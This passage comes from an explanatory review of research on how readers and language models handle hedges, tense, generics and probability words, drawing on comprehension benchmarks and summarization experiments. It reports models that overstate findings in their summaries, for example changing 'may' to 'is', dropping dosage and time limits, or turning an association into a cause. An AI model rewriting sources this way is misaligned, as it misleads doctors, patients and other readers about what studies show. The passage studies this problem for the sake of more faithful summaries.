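| XYZ might be an effective treatment | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| XYZ is an effective treatment | 6% | 52% | 4% |

ChatGPT-5 showed no clear preference for generics over "suggests", splitting almost evenly, 26 chats to 24. It still differed greatly from people. Its answers described the generic as confident and easy for non-experts to use, while people often called it overconfident.

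People preferred "The study suggests" even though hedged conclusions had scored lower on credibility. This may be partly because the hedged conclusions in the survey included some with "might", which few people chose here. One person objected that you don't need "any study at all" to say that something might work. "The study suggests" is also a hedge, but it tells the reader that there was a study. According to Peters and colleagues, DeJesus's team had found that undergraduates often rated generics introduced by "demonstrates" or "shows" as at least as conclusive as bare ones.

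When they write, people can also prefer a wording that makes a finding less convincing to them as readers. If there has been only one study, an honest writer may want the slightly less convincing sentence.

One person rejected "was" because it could mean that the treatment "used to be effective but now it is not". The nurse drew the same inference about Scotty. Others liked "was" because it described only what had happened in the study and let readers decide how far the result applied.

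### Why the results on the past tense differ

Clelland and Haigh found that the past tense made no difference, but Peters and colleagues later found that it made conclusions seem narrower. Peters and colleagues suggest that the results differ because they tested experts as well as laypeople. That explains part of the difference, since the experts responded most. But the laypeople in their study still rated past-tense conclusions about a quarter of a point lower, or 6% of the scale's range. A 6-point drop in Clelland and Haigh's percentages would have been easy to see.

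Clelland and Haigh suggest that readers notice tense only when they can compare the two forms. This fits DeJesus's experiments but can't explain why these two studies disagree, because people in both saw a mixture of wordings and never saw the same finding twice.

The difference between the questions may explain more. Peters and colleagues asked whether a conclusion applied only to the people studied, which is very close to what the past tense marks on Klein's account. Clelland and Haigh asked how many patients would benefit. The past tense doesn't indicate whether the drug helped many patients or few, so it gives no reason for the percentage to fall. The word "some" does indicate how many, and it lowered the percentage. Clelland and Haigh's result on the question about people from diverse backgrounds is harder to explain this way, because that question is also about how far a finding extends.

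Newspaper headlines also routinely use the present tense for single past events, as in "Mayor resigns". Readers can therefore take "Stroke Patients Recover Arm Use With Virtual Reality" as news about certain patients, which is nearly what the version with "recovered" means. Sentences in journal articles don't use the present tense this way. An experiment could separate these explanations by asking the same readers both questions about both headlines and ordinary sentences.

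For now, the usual advice to authors looks too optimistic. Callanan contrasted "What the 5-year-olds in this study did" with "What 5-year-olds do", and hardly anyone would confuse those. But her careful version has "the" and "in this study" as well as the past tense, and those extra words may account for most of the difference in meaning. Peters and Chin-Yee count a change from past to present tense as a broadening in their study of 4,900 model-written summaries. That is a sound way to measure fidelity to the source, but not every such change necessarily misleads a lay reader, who may well have read the original past tense as a general claim.

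### What people take "likely" to mean

Tense and "some" affect how widely people think a finding applies. Words such as "likely" are meant to convey how probable it is, and researchers can ask readers what numerical probability they take these words to mean.

Sherman Kent, who ran the office that wrote the CIA's national intelligence estimates, described in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) how people understood the same hedge differently. In 1951 his office wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc "should be considered a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what that meant, Kent put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official was startled, because he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording with him what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 80 to 20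 in favor of an attack to 80 to 20 against.

Kent proposed fixed meanings, such as 75% for "probable" (plus or minus about 12 points) and 93% for "almost certain" (plus or minus about 6). Some colleagues objected that numbers would make their judgments look more exact than they were. Kent called them "poets" and his own side "mathematicians".

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, later adopted a scale of the same kind:

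| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC's likelihood ranges overlap, so anything that is "very likely" is also "likely". But a reader who sees "likely" will probably infer that the authors weren't prepared to say "very likely", much as "some" suggests "not all". The IPCC also rates its confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. It can therefore have high confidence that something is unlikely, which probably confuses many readers.

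In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), the psychologist David Budescu, with Broomell and Por, tested whether the public reads these terms as the IPCC defines them. They gave people sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability the authors had in mind. The answers varied widely and were too close to 50%. People took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the IPCC intended, and "very unlikely" to mean a higher one. The answers also varied with people's politics and their views on climate change, so two readers can each take the same "likely" as support for what they already thought.

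Putting a number in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", helped readers more than giving them access to the table of definitions. Budescu, Por and colleagues repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages and found the same pattern nearly everywhere (*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, 2014).

Some of the pull toward 50% may come from the scale. If the right answer is 95%, a careless reader can guess 60 points too low but at most 5 points too high, so careless answers lower the average. This wouldn't explain why a number in the sentence helps more than the same number in a table, unless putting it in the sentence also makes readers less careless. That is quite possible, and the advice to writers would be the same.

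A writer who uses "likely" for 70% may follow the IPCC's table and still leave readers with the wrong probability. The same problem arises with language models, which don't always interpret these words as people do.

### Hedged answers from AI systems

The experiments so far measured how people interpret a sentence. With AI systems, researchers can also measure whether people follow the system's answer.

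In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, most of them with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but", people trusted the system less, agreed with it less often, and got more questions right. The gain seems to have come from following fewer wrong answers, though they still followed many. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant. The evidence that the two kinds of hedge differ is weaker than this contrast suggests, because effects of nearly the same size can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

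Hedging can raise or lower the number of questions people get right, depending on which answers the model hedges. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. A person who always follows it also gets 70. Now suppose it hedges 30 answers, and the person uses their own judgment on those and is right half the time. If 20 of the 30 hedged answers were wrong, the person gets 60 right by following the 70 unhedged answers and another 15 by their own judgment, for a total of 75. If the model instead hedges 30 answers at random, the person gets only 49 right from the unhedged answers, and the total falls to 64, which is lower than if the model had never hedged.

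In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) tied hedges to the model's confidence. People read a question with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated how likely the answer was to be right. With the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated the answers' accuracy and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers, though those answers were no more accurate.

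The researchers then had the models begin their answers with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", chosen to match the probability that the model gave to its answer. With these phrases, people estimated the models' accuracy more closely and got better at spotting wrong answers. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all long since replaced, but the experiment mainly tests how people respond to the phrases. It supports training models to express their uncertainty faithfully, provided that they are more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

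In *Confronting verbalized uncertainty* (2025), Xu, Song and Lee compared systems that expressed high, medium or low uncertainty, and found that people trusted the medium one most and performed best with it. The finding comes from six fairly small groups, so the best level could easily differ for another task.

Explanations and sources, as well as hedges, affect how much people rely on a model's answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that people relied more on answers that came with an explanation, whether the answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or when the explanations contradicted themselves. Unlike a hedge such as "may", a link lets readers check whether the source makes the claim.

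## Comprehension tests of language models

When a language model drops "may" from a summary, it may have misunderstood the word or cut it despite understanding it. Researchers try to find out which by asking models what a qualified sentence commits its writer to. A model that fails such a test will probably keep qualifiers only by chance, but passing doesn't guarantee that it will keep them when it writes.

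### Whether a reported event happened

The oldest of these tests concern veridicality, or whether a sentence lets a reader infer that its embedded clause is true. In FactBank (2009), Roser Saurí and James Pustejovsky labelled events in news stories as certain, probable or possible, and recorded whose view that was. In "The company said that the trial had succeeded", the company presents the success as certain, but the journalist does not vouch for it. CommitmentBank (2019), by Marie-Catherine de Marneffe, Mandy Simons and Judith Tonhauser, contains 1,200 short passages, each with a clause under a negation, question, modal or "if". It also includes people's ratings of how committed the writer is to the truth of that clause.

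In *How Well Do NLI Models Capture Verb Veridicality?* (2019), Alexis Ross and Ellie Pavlick tested BERT, an early language model, on 1,500 sentence pairs with 137 verbs. People inferred the truth of the embedded clause somewhat more readily than linguistic theory predicts, and BERT did so more readily still. A reader with this bias takes "The authors claimed that the drug works" as a sign that the drug works. *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (2024) reported that much larger models still struggled with passages that qualified a statement with "might" or "it is unlikely that".

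### Belief, knowledge and fact

KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions in 13 task types, tests the verbs "know" and "believe". Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, first tried it on 15 models, and the version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (2025) covers 24. The questions put true and false statements into fixed templates. These examples use the back-pain drug:

| Kind of task | Example |
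|---|---|
| Verification | I know that the drug reduces pain. Is it true that the drug reduces pain? |
| Confirmation | James believes that the drug reduces pain. Does James believe that the drug reduces pain? |
| Recursive knowledge | James knows that Mary knows that the drug reduces pain. Is it true that the drug reduces pain? |

Confirmation looks trivial, since the first sentence contains the answer. Yet models often got it wrong when the belief was false and belonged to the user. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), the newer models, meaning GPT-4o (May 2024) and later, were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one after "I believe that". For older models the figure was 38.6%. After "Mary believes that", the newer models lost only 1.6% and the older ones 15.5%. (These are apparently percentage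 points.)

The models tended to correct the user instead of confirming the belief, and this may be helpfulness rather than confusion. Someone who says "I believe this drug cures back pain overnight" probably needs to hear that it doesn't. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a management researcher quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*, accepts the correction but objects to its coming before the model has identified what the user believes. "Yes, you do, but it isn't true" would answer the question and correct the mistake, and a doctor taking a patient's history would need both parts.

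Still, people rarely ask whether they believe what they have just said they believe, so a model that takes the question as a request for a fact check is making a reasonable guess about what the user wants. The results for Mary support this explanation. The verb and the logic are the same in both cases, and a model that misunderstood "believe" should have gone wrong about Mary too. Training that rewards models for correcting users' mistakes would explain the difference better, though Suzgun and colleagues' figures don't prove that it is the cause. The newer models did well with third-person statements, the form that summaries of research nearly always use ("the authors believe").

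The questions with "know" are harder to interpret when the statement is false. "Know" is factive, so the first sentence is then false too. A model that understands the verb can either accept that sentence and answer that the drug works, or go by the facts and answer that it doesn't.

Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, compared more kinds of attribution by measuring how often each made a model switch from a correct answer to a false one. They took 3,462 facts, made a false version of each and worded it in 19 ways, such as "My brother believes the capital of France is London". They then asked the model whether London was the capital and whether Paris was, and counted a switch only if it answered yes for London and no for Paris. The analysis covered 16 openly available models with up to 30 billion parameters (weights).

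Models were less likely to accept a claim worded as a belief report or with "might", and more likely to accept one attributed to an authority, as in "According to the World Factbook". A sensible reader would rank these wordings in the same order. The models therefore respond to hedges and attribution, but they were still wrong whenever they accepted that London was the capital because somebody's brother thought so.

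Commands were among the most persuasive wordings. Du and colleagues' examples, "Remember that" and "Don't forget that", both contain factive verbs, so the models may have been responding to those verbs rather than to the command. "Suppose London is the capital of France" also scored high, but a person asked the same question after that sentence might well answer as if it were true.

### "Must", "may" and "probably"

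Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, adapted a task that psychologists use with young children. A toy is in a red, green or blue box. In one version, the model is told that the red and green boxes are empty, so the toy "must" be in the blue one. In the other, it is told only that the red box is empty, so the toy "may" be in the blue one. The setup is almost exactly von Fintel and Gillies's example of the ball in box A, B or C. Because the clues either settle the toy's location or leave it open, the test avoids their dispute over whether "must" is weak.

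The team wrote 150 such stories and gave them to eight models. The models had to fill a gap with the right word, give the number of the right word, or give the number of the right sentence. The last column shows how often a model was right about both versions of a story:

| Model | Correct | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 51.2% | 2.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 55.2% | 11.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 45.1% |
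| Llama3.1-70B | 91.1% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.3% | 90.7% |

Qwen2-7B was right half the time only because it gave almost the same answer to both versions. Across the models, most mistakes came in stories where "may" was right, so the models tended to choose the stronger word. A summarizer with the same tendency would present possibilities as conclusions. The best model came close to the 97–100% that adults scored on the original task in an earlier study, but two of the four larger models got only about 80% right.

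A second experiment used stories in which one person moves an object while another is out of the room. The models had to complete statements about the facts and about each person's beliefs with "know", "believe" or "doubt". Llama3.1-70B did best, with 72.8% correct, but it never got all eight statements about a story right. If its errors had been random, it would have done so in about seven of the 90 attempts ($0.728^8 \approx 0.08$), so they must have clustered on certain kinds of statement. All the models did much worse on beliefs than on facts.

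Li and colleagues suggest that models express uncertainty badly partly because they know too little about what these words mean. The results fit that explanation for the small models. Changing the answer format made little consistent difference, so confusion over the instructions is probably not the cause. For the large models, the first experiment is weak evidence either way. A program that counted the remaining boxes and wrote "must" for one and "may" for two would get a perfect score without being able to use either word in a sentence about a drug. The title uses the word "representations", but the team measured only the models' choices, not their internal states.

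"May" can also give permission, as in "You may leave". *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) tested whether models distinguish senses like this from the "may" of possibility, but the largest model had only 6.9 billion parameters. It is an open question whether larger models can do so without rich clues from the context.

More recent models took part in a test by Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*. They asked 29 models whether one sentence follows from another, using 14,320 prompts about people going to parties and similar events. If Savir is probably going to be at the party, then he might be there, but it isn't certain that he will be. Because many models favored "yes" or "no" whatever the question, Hasan and colleagues scored each model separately on questions whose right answer was "yes" and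 on those whose right answer was "no", and took the lower score:

$$\text{floor} = \min(\text{accuracy where "yes" is right},\ \text{accuracy where "no" is right})$$

A model that always says "yes" has a floor of 0, and one that guesses at random has a floor of 0.5. Only nine of the 29 models did better than 0.5. The first two columns of figures below cover questions without a negation:

| Model | Accepts valid inferences | Rejects invalid inferences | Floor |
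|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 98% | 98% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 65% | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89% | 87% | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67% | 89% | 0.46 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 100% | 3% | 0.10 |

The floor makes the better models look worse than they probably are. Opus 4.7 got nearly nine in ten of the plain questions right, but its floor is low because it got only 25% of the negated questions about invalid inferences right. The answer key for some of those negated questions is doubtful. For example, a model reads "Savir might be at the party" and has to say whether it is false that he will probably be there. The benchmark counts "yes" as correct, but "might" leaves open whether he will probably come, so a model that has to choose may reasonably say "no". The answer key is sound for the questions that ask whether it is valid or invalid to *conclude* that he will probably come, and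 Gemma 4 31B got practically all of those right.

This defense doesn't help the smallest models. Qwen3 0.6B accepted 97% of the invalid inferences even in plain questions, including the step from "probably" to "certain".

Anyone who combines findings needs to avoid assuming that two probable claims are probably both true. If two independent results each have a 60% chance of being true, the chance that both are true is only 36%. In 96% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 refused to infer that two people would probably both be at a party because each probably would. In only 56% of cases did it refuse to infer that someone who would probably attend an event and probably give a talk there would probably do both. The second version is less clear-cut for a reader who uses background knowledge, since people who attend an event to speak there will usually do both. Hasan and colleagues turned off the models' step-by-step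 reasoning wherever they could and scored the first word of the answer, so their figures describe immediate answers. They also didn't test people, many of whom find "Does it not follow that" questions confusing.

To test words such as "likely", researchers can ask a model what probability each word conveys, as Sherman Kent asked his colleagues, and compare its answers with people's. According to Li and colleagues, Sileo and Moens (2023) found that earlier models struggled with probability words and improved after training on people's interpretations. Catarina Belém and colleagues (*Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, 2024) asked ten models and a group of people what probability a speaker had in mind. Seven of the models gave answers broadly similar to people's. But the models' answers depended more than people's on whether the speaker's statement was true,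 although the question was only about the speaker's confidence. A summarizer with the same weakness might change an author's "possibly" to "probably" because it already rates the finding as probable.

### "Some", "all" and generics

*Bears, all bears, and some bears* (Padmanabhan, Song and Misra, 2026) repeats a 2002 experiment with language models. In the original, Susan Gelman and colleagues taught children and adults a made-up fact about a kind of animal. Participants were most willing to apply the fact to a new bear after hearing "all bears", less willing after the generic "bears", and least willing after "some bears". Padmanabhan and colleagues gave models premises such as "all bears have the T9 hormone" and asked whether a particular bear had it. The hormone was invented, so the models had to rely on the wording to answer.

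The team first checked whether the models could recognize the animals and understood "all" and "some". Only two of the ten passed, both small models from the Qwen3-VL family. Several of the others did no better than chance when told that 20 of 20 blocks were red and asked whether all were red. The two that passed ranked the three wordings as people do. In their middle layers, the internal states for "every bear" lay close to those for "all bears", and those for "a bear" lay close to those for the generic "bears". The models had therefore grouped the sentences by meaning and not just by spelling, though this doesn't show that they used the grouping to answer. The experiment didn't test "most", which would often be the accurate quantifier for a trial.

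In *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization*, Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2024) generated about 370,000 examples and exceptions for some 17,000 generics. For "Birds can fly", a sparrow is an example and a penguin is an exception. Models tended to treat generics as universal statements, as if "Birds can fly" meant that all birds can, and they sometimes had trouble reasoning about the exceptions. This is compatible with the earlier study, since a model can find "all bears" a slightly stronger premise than "bears" and still treat the generic as nearly universal.

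Many people make the same mistake and accept "All ducks lay eggs," although male ducks don't. So a model can interpret generics as people do and still overgeneralize when it restates them.

Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, asked what leads models to accept a generic in the first place. They started from a formula that Ryu and colleagues fitted to people's judgments in 2022:

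$$A = -1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C - 0.01\,PC$$

$A$ is how acceptable people find the generic, from −3 to +3. $P$ is the percentage chance that a member of the kind has the property. $C$, also from −3 to +3, is how strongly the property points to that kind rather than a similar one. The formula gives these values:

| | Rare property ($P = 10$) | Common property ($P = 90$) |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctive ($C = 2$) | 0.7 | 2.3 |
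| Not distinctive ($C = -1$) | −2.5 | 1.5 |

"Mosquitoes carry malaria" belongs in the top left cell because few mosquitoes carry it, but an insect that does is very likely to be a mosquito. Distinctiveness makes a large difference for rare properties and a small one for common ones.

The two factors generally shifted the ratings of the twelve models, which included two reasoning models from 2026, in the same direction as people's ratings, though less clearly. The factors explained 55% of the variation in people's ratings of generics about properties, but only 3% to 42% of the variation in the models' ratings. Part of that gap is an artifact, because the human ratings are averages over many people while each model gave a single whole number. In six of the smaller models, Abassy and colleagues also altered the internal states along a direction associated with each factor, and the ratings moved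 as the factor predicted. This is stronger evidence than Padmanabhan and colleagues' groupings, because it shows that changing the internal state changes the answer.

The models departed from accounts of human judgment in how they treated danger. They identified carrying malaria as a striking property, but that did not make them more likely to accept the generic. On Leslie's theory, a handful of cases should be enough for people to accept "The drug causes liver failure", whereas models that judge as these did would need about as much evidence for liver failure as for a dry mouth. The models' acceptance depended most on whether they judged the statement factually true. This is less informative than it sounds, because judging "Ravens are black" to be true is hardly different from accepting it.

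### Tense, evidentials and overstated claims

This work has hardly examined tense, and none of the benchmarks described here compares a past-tense finding with the same finding in the present tense. The nearest evidence is the survey by Peters and colleagues, in which two models rated both versions about equally broad. But the survey asked how widely a conclusion applies, which is not quite a comprehension test, and lay readers in other experiments often ignored the tense too. A researcher could easily tell a model that a drug reduced pain in a trial and ask whether the writer has claimed that it reduces pain in other patients. A harder version would use the ambiguous sentence "The authors found that the drug reduced pain".

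Evidentials have received little more attention. Du and colleagues included hearsay ("I've heard that") and found no clear effect on how persuasive a claim was, but they tested only English. Li and colleagues left for future work the languages that express such meanings with endings. A translation from Tariana, for example, could either keep or drop the information that the speaker only smelled the chicken.

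The task closest to checking a summary is in *Sci2Pol* (Wu, Furnas and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for turning papers into briefs for policymakers. In its verification tasks, models judge whether a paper or a piece of evidence supports a given claim. The 13 models averaged between 76% and 86%. An average like this can hide a tendency to approve too many claims, which Wu and colleagues examine separately as over-endorsement.

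The wrong answers in one of these tasks also limit what it can reveal about scope. The task contains 700 policy implications, some taken from briefs by the papers' own authors and the rest written by another model to contradict the papers. Suppose a paper reports that insulation lowered heating bills in 300 homes in one city. "Insulation raised heating bills" contradicts it, and a model can spot that without noticing the sample or the tense. The paper neither supports nor contradicts "Insulation lowers heating bills everywhere", but the only labels are "support" and "contradict". A model that chose "support" would approve an overgeneralization, and the task doesn't let it limit that answer to the homes in the study.

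## Rewriting and summarizing experiments

Researchers measure how often language models lose qualifiers by asking them to summarize or rewrite a text and comparing the result with the original. Three recent experiments did this on a large scale. They counted different kinds of change, which may be why one experiment's practical advice conflicts with the others' results.

### Ten models and 4,900 summaries

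Peters and Chin-Yee had ten models write 4,300 summaries of 200 abstracts and 600 summaries of full medical articles, testing the newest in March 2025. Half of the abstracts came from *The Lancet*, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and the *BMJ*, and the rest from science journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. Coders marked a text as "generalized" if it stated at least one result as a generic, in the present tense or as a recommendation. They counted an overgeneralization when a summary was generalized and the original text was not.

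One example concerns dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. In a summary by LLaMA 3.3 70B, it "is an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in young people with type 2 diabetes. The abstract's conclusion was much narrower:

| | Abstract | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | "Was superior" | "Is" |
| Comparison | Better than placebo | "Effective" |
| Dose | 0.75 or 1.5 mg once a week | Missing |
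| Period | Through 26 weeks | Missing |
| Other treatment | With or without metformin or basal insulin | Missing |
| Body mass index | No effect | Missing |
| Safety | Not part of the conclusion | "Safe" |

The missing time period probably matters most, since people take diabetes drugs for years. "With or without metformin or basal insulin" is also a limit, though it hardly sounds like one. It shows a doctor what else the patients were taking, and that the conclusion doesn't cover patients on other drugs. The result for body mass index doesn't limit the claim about blood sugar, although patients hoping to lose weight would want to know it. "Safe" is an addition, because the trial may well have produced good safety data, but there is none in the quoted conclusion.

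Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20% contained a generalized claim. The table gives the percentage for the models' summaries of the same abstracts, using three different prompts. (Peters and Chin-Yee tried only the first prompt on some models.)

| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" | "Do not introduce any inaccuracies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
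| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | | |
| Claude 2 | 19% | | |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | | |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | | |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |

Only 80 of the abstracts could be broadened. After a plain request, LLaMA 3.3 broadened 71 of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 14. Each of the six newer models narrowed the claims in only two to five summaries.

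These percentages are easier to interpret than the published odds ratios. Peters and Chin-Yee describe LLaMA 3.3's summaries as 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain a generalized conclusion, but 39 is an odds ratio. It can't be a ratio of probabilities, since 39 times the abstracts' 20% is 780%. The odds of a generalized conclusion were about 8 to 1 for the summaries and 1 to 4 for the abstracts, which gives a ratio of 32, or 39 after adjusting for other factors. Going by the percentages, the summaries were about 4.5 times as likely as the abstracts to contain a generalized conclusion.

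The same caution applies to the comparison with human experts. Peters and Chin-Yee report that models' summaries of full articles were "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalizations than those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, but this is also an odds ratio (4.85). In the earlier review of 143 *Journal Watch* summaries, 55% contained a generalized claim. If the human rate here was similar, the models' rate would be about 86%, or 1.6 times as high.

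The type of journal also made a large difference. Of the 100 science abstracts, 88 already contained a generalized claim, compared with only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts. After a plain request, between 83 and 91 of the four older models' science summaries contained one, so practically all of these models' net broadening took place in medical abstracts. The newer models summarized only medical abstracts. LLaMA 3.3's rate for these, 89%, is almost exactly the rate in the science journals' own abstracts. This fits Chin-Yee's suggestion in Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* that models may pick up broad claims from their training data. He and Peters also suspect that preference training contributes.

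Peters and Chin-Yee advise people to use Claude for summaries, because its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. The evidence for this is good for Claude 2 but weak for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose summaries contained a generalized claim twice as often as the abstracts. Its rate was 40%, almost the same as the 41% for ChatGPT-4.5, which they list among the models that overgeneralized. The p-values were 0.064 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.047 for ChatGPT-4.5, so only the the second is below 0.05. Neither meets the threshold of 0.025 that Peters and Chin-Yee give for this comparison in their methods.

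### A count of tense changes

The total number of overgeneralizations turns out to be a count of changes in tense. For the older models, the published breakdown shows how many of the 200 summaries introduced each kind of claim after a plain request:

| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | LLaMA 2 70B | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All overgeneralizations | 23 | 41 | 43 | 10 |
| Past to present tense | 23 | 41 | 43 | 10 |
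| Non-generic to generic | 31 | 51 | 53 | 13 |
| Description to advice | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The first two rows are identical for this prompt and the other two. This is because a generic is defined as a present-tense claim, and advice such as "doctors should prescribe it" presumably counts as present tense too. A text is therefore "generalized" whenever it states a result in the present tense.

The row for generics is larger than the total because the total excludes summaries of abstracts that already contained a present-tense claim. If an abstract concludes "Most patients benefit from the drug" and the summary reads "Patients benefit from the drug", the summary has introduced a generic by dropping "most", but the total doesn't include it. GPT-4 Turbo must have produced at least ten such summaries, the difference between 51 and 41. The total therefore leaves out some summaries that dropped a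 quantifier and includes summaries that changed only the tense. This is unfortunate, since in Clelland and Haigh's experiment "some" affected readers' estimates and the past tense did not.

Two of the published examples show how much the counted cases can differ. In one, an abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated with" less cancer among adults with obesity. DeepSeek wrote "The study concluded that bariatric surgery is associated with" less cancer, and kept both the patient group and the comparison with patients who had no surgery. The only change that matters is in the embedded tense, from "was" to "is". DeepSeek's summary still attributes the claim to the study, and a reader would learn much the same from either version.

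The other abstract was about women who had had diabetes in pregnancy. Each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. In ChatGPT-4o's summary, "every additional healthy lifestyle choice significantly lowers the risk". The model turned an association into a cause and dropped any sign that the result came from one study. Each of the two summaries counts as one overgeneralization.

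Mild cases are probably common. Peters and Chin-Yee chose nine examples at random, and seven contain a phrase such as "the study concluded that" or "the findings suggest". They acknowledge that many of the broader claims were hedged, but reply that the original authors may have had good reason not to make those claims at all. That is a fair objection to the summaries as reports of a paper, but it doesn't show that nine in ten of LLaMA 3.3's summaries would mislead a doctor as badly as the one about dulaglutide might.

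### Changes in certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, left tense aside and measured certainty distortion. Let $c(x)$ be the certainty that a text expresses, from 0 to 1, $x_o$ the original and $x_M$ the model's version. The change for one text, and the certainty distortion (CD) for a set of $N$ texts, are

$$
\delta = c(x_M) - c(x_o), \qquad \text{CD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\delta_i \neq 0]
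$$

The term in the sum equals 1 if certainty changed and 0 if it didn't. CD is therefore the share of texts whose certainty changed, regardless of how much. If 30 of 100 sentences become more certain and 20 less certain, CD is 50%. Because $c$ can't be measured directly, the team had another model, GPT-5.4-mini, compare the two versions and judge which sounded more certain and whether the difference was clear or slight.

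The researchers used 397 single-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of which they selected for their uncertainty. Five models paraphrased all of these sentences. They also rewrote the findings as a *New York Times* journalist might, and the X-ray sentences in plain language for patients. These are the CD rates:

| Model | Findings, paraphrase | Findings, news | X-rays, paraphrase | X-rays, plain language |
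|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 38% | 44% | 26% | 13% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43% | 58% | 31% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 75% | 29% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60% | 75% | 24% | 27% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64% | 69% | 38% | 26% |

Most of these changes were slight. When Belem and colleagues counted only versions that sounded clearly more or less certain, the rates for news rewriting fell to between 4% and 16%. When slight changes were also counted, human-written news versions of the same findings changed certainty in 24% of cases. The models changed it more often, but the journalists had more context than a single sentence and had not been asked to rewrite one.

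The news versions often replaced the researchers' cautious verb. One paper stated that its studies "provide evidence that" growth factors can make amputation wounds regenerate, but Claude Haiku's version began "Scientists have discovered that". "Discovered" is factive, so the new sentence presents the finding as true as well as strengthening the report. GPT-5.4-nano changed little more than a few words of the original sentence, and it often kept phrases such as "We find". Its score is therefore low partly because it didn't write much like a journalist.

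Belem and colleagues suggest that certainty changed more in scientific findings than in X-ray sentences because models have seen similar findings in training and fall back on familiar phrasings. For paraphrases, the prompts could also explain the difference. The researchers told the models to avoid copying phrases from the original scientific sentences, which ruled out the safest way of preserving "may", but gave no such instruction for X-ray sentences. This can't be the whole explanation, because when the models paraphrased whole documents, the ban on copying applied to the X-ray reports instead, and scientific claims still changed more often.

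### More certain or less certain

Three of the five models, Claude Haiku, Gemini and Qwen3, raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, for both scientific findings and X-ray sentences. The other two, GPT-5.4-nano and Llama, raised and lowered it about equally often for scientific findings. For X-ray sentences, GPT-5.4-nano raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it, while Llama lowered it more often. Averaged over all five models, 27% of the scientific paraphrases sounded more certain than the original and 24% less certain, compared with 40% and 25% of news versions.

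A very tentative sentence can hardly become more tentative, so we should expect some rise in certainty. The researchers therefore compared the quarter of scientific findings that sounded least certain with the quarter that sounded most certain. Four of the models raised certainty for 50% to 75% of the least certain findings but lowered it for only 20% to 50% of the most certain. If the models were only pulling findings toward a middling level of confidence, these two rates should be about equal. Claude Haiku and Gemini also strengthened about a fifth of the most certain findings. For example, "We show" became "Our analysis proves" in a finding that a single meal had a long-lasting impact.

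Shortening explains part of the upward trend in certainty, since hedges take up space and shorter versions were more likely to sound more certain. But even when news versions stayed within one word of the original length, several models made about half of them sound more certain.

The models changed the certainty of claims less often in whole documents, but the changes were more lopsided. When the models paraphrased or summarized 500 abstracts, 15% to 25% of the claims that appeared in both the original and the new version changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. The team calls this initial evidence because it has not yet tested its method as thoroughly on documents.

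### Repeated paraphrase, larger models and prior belief

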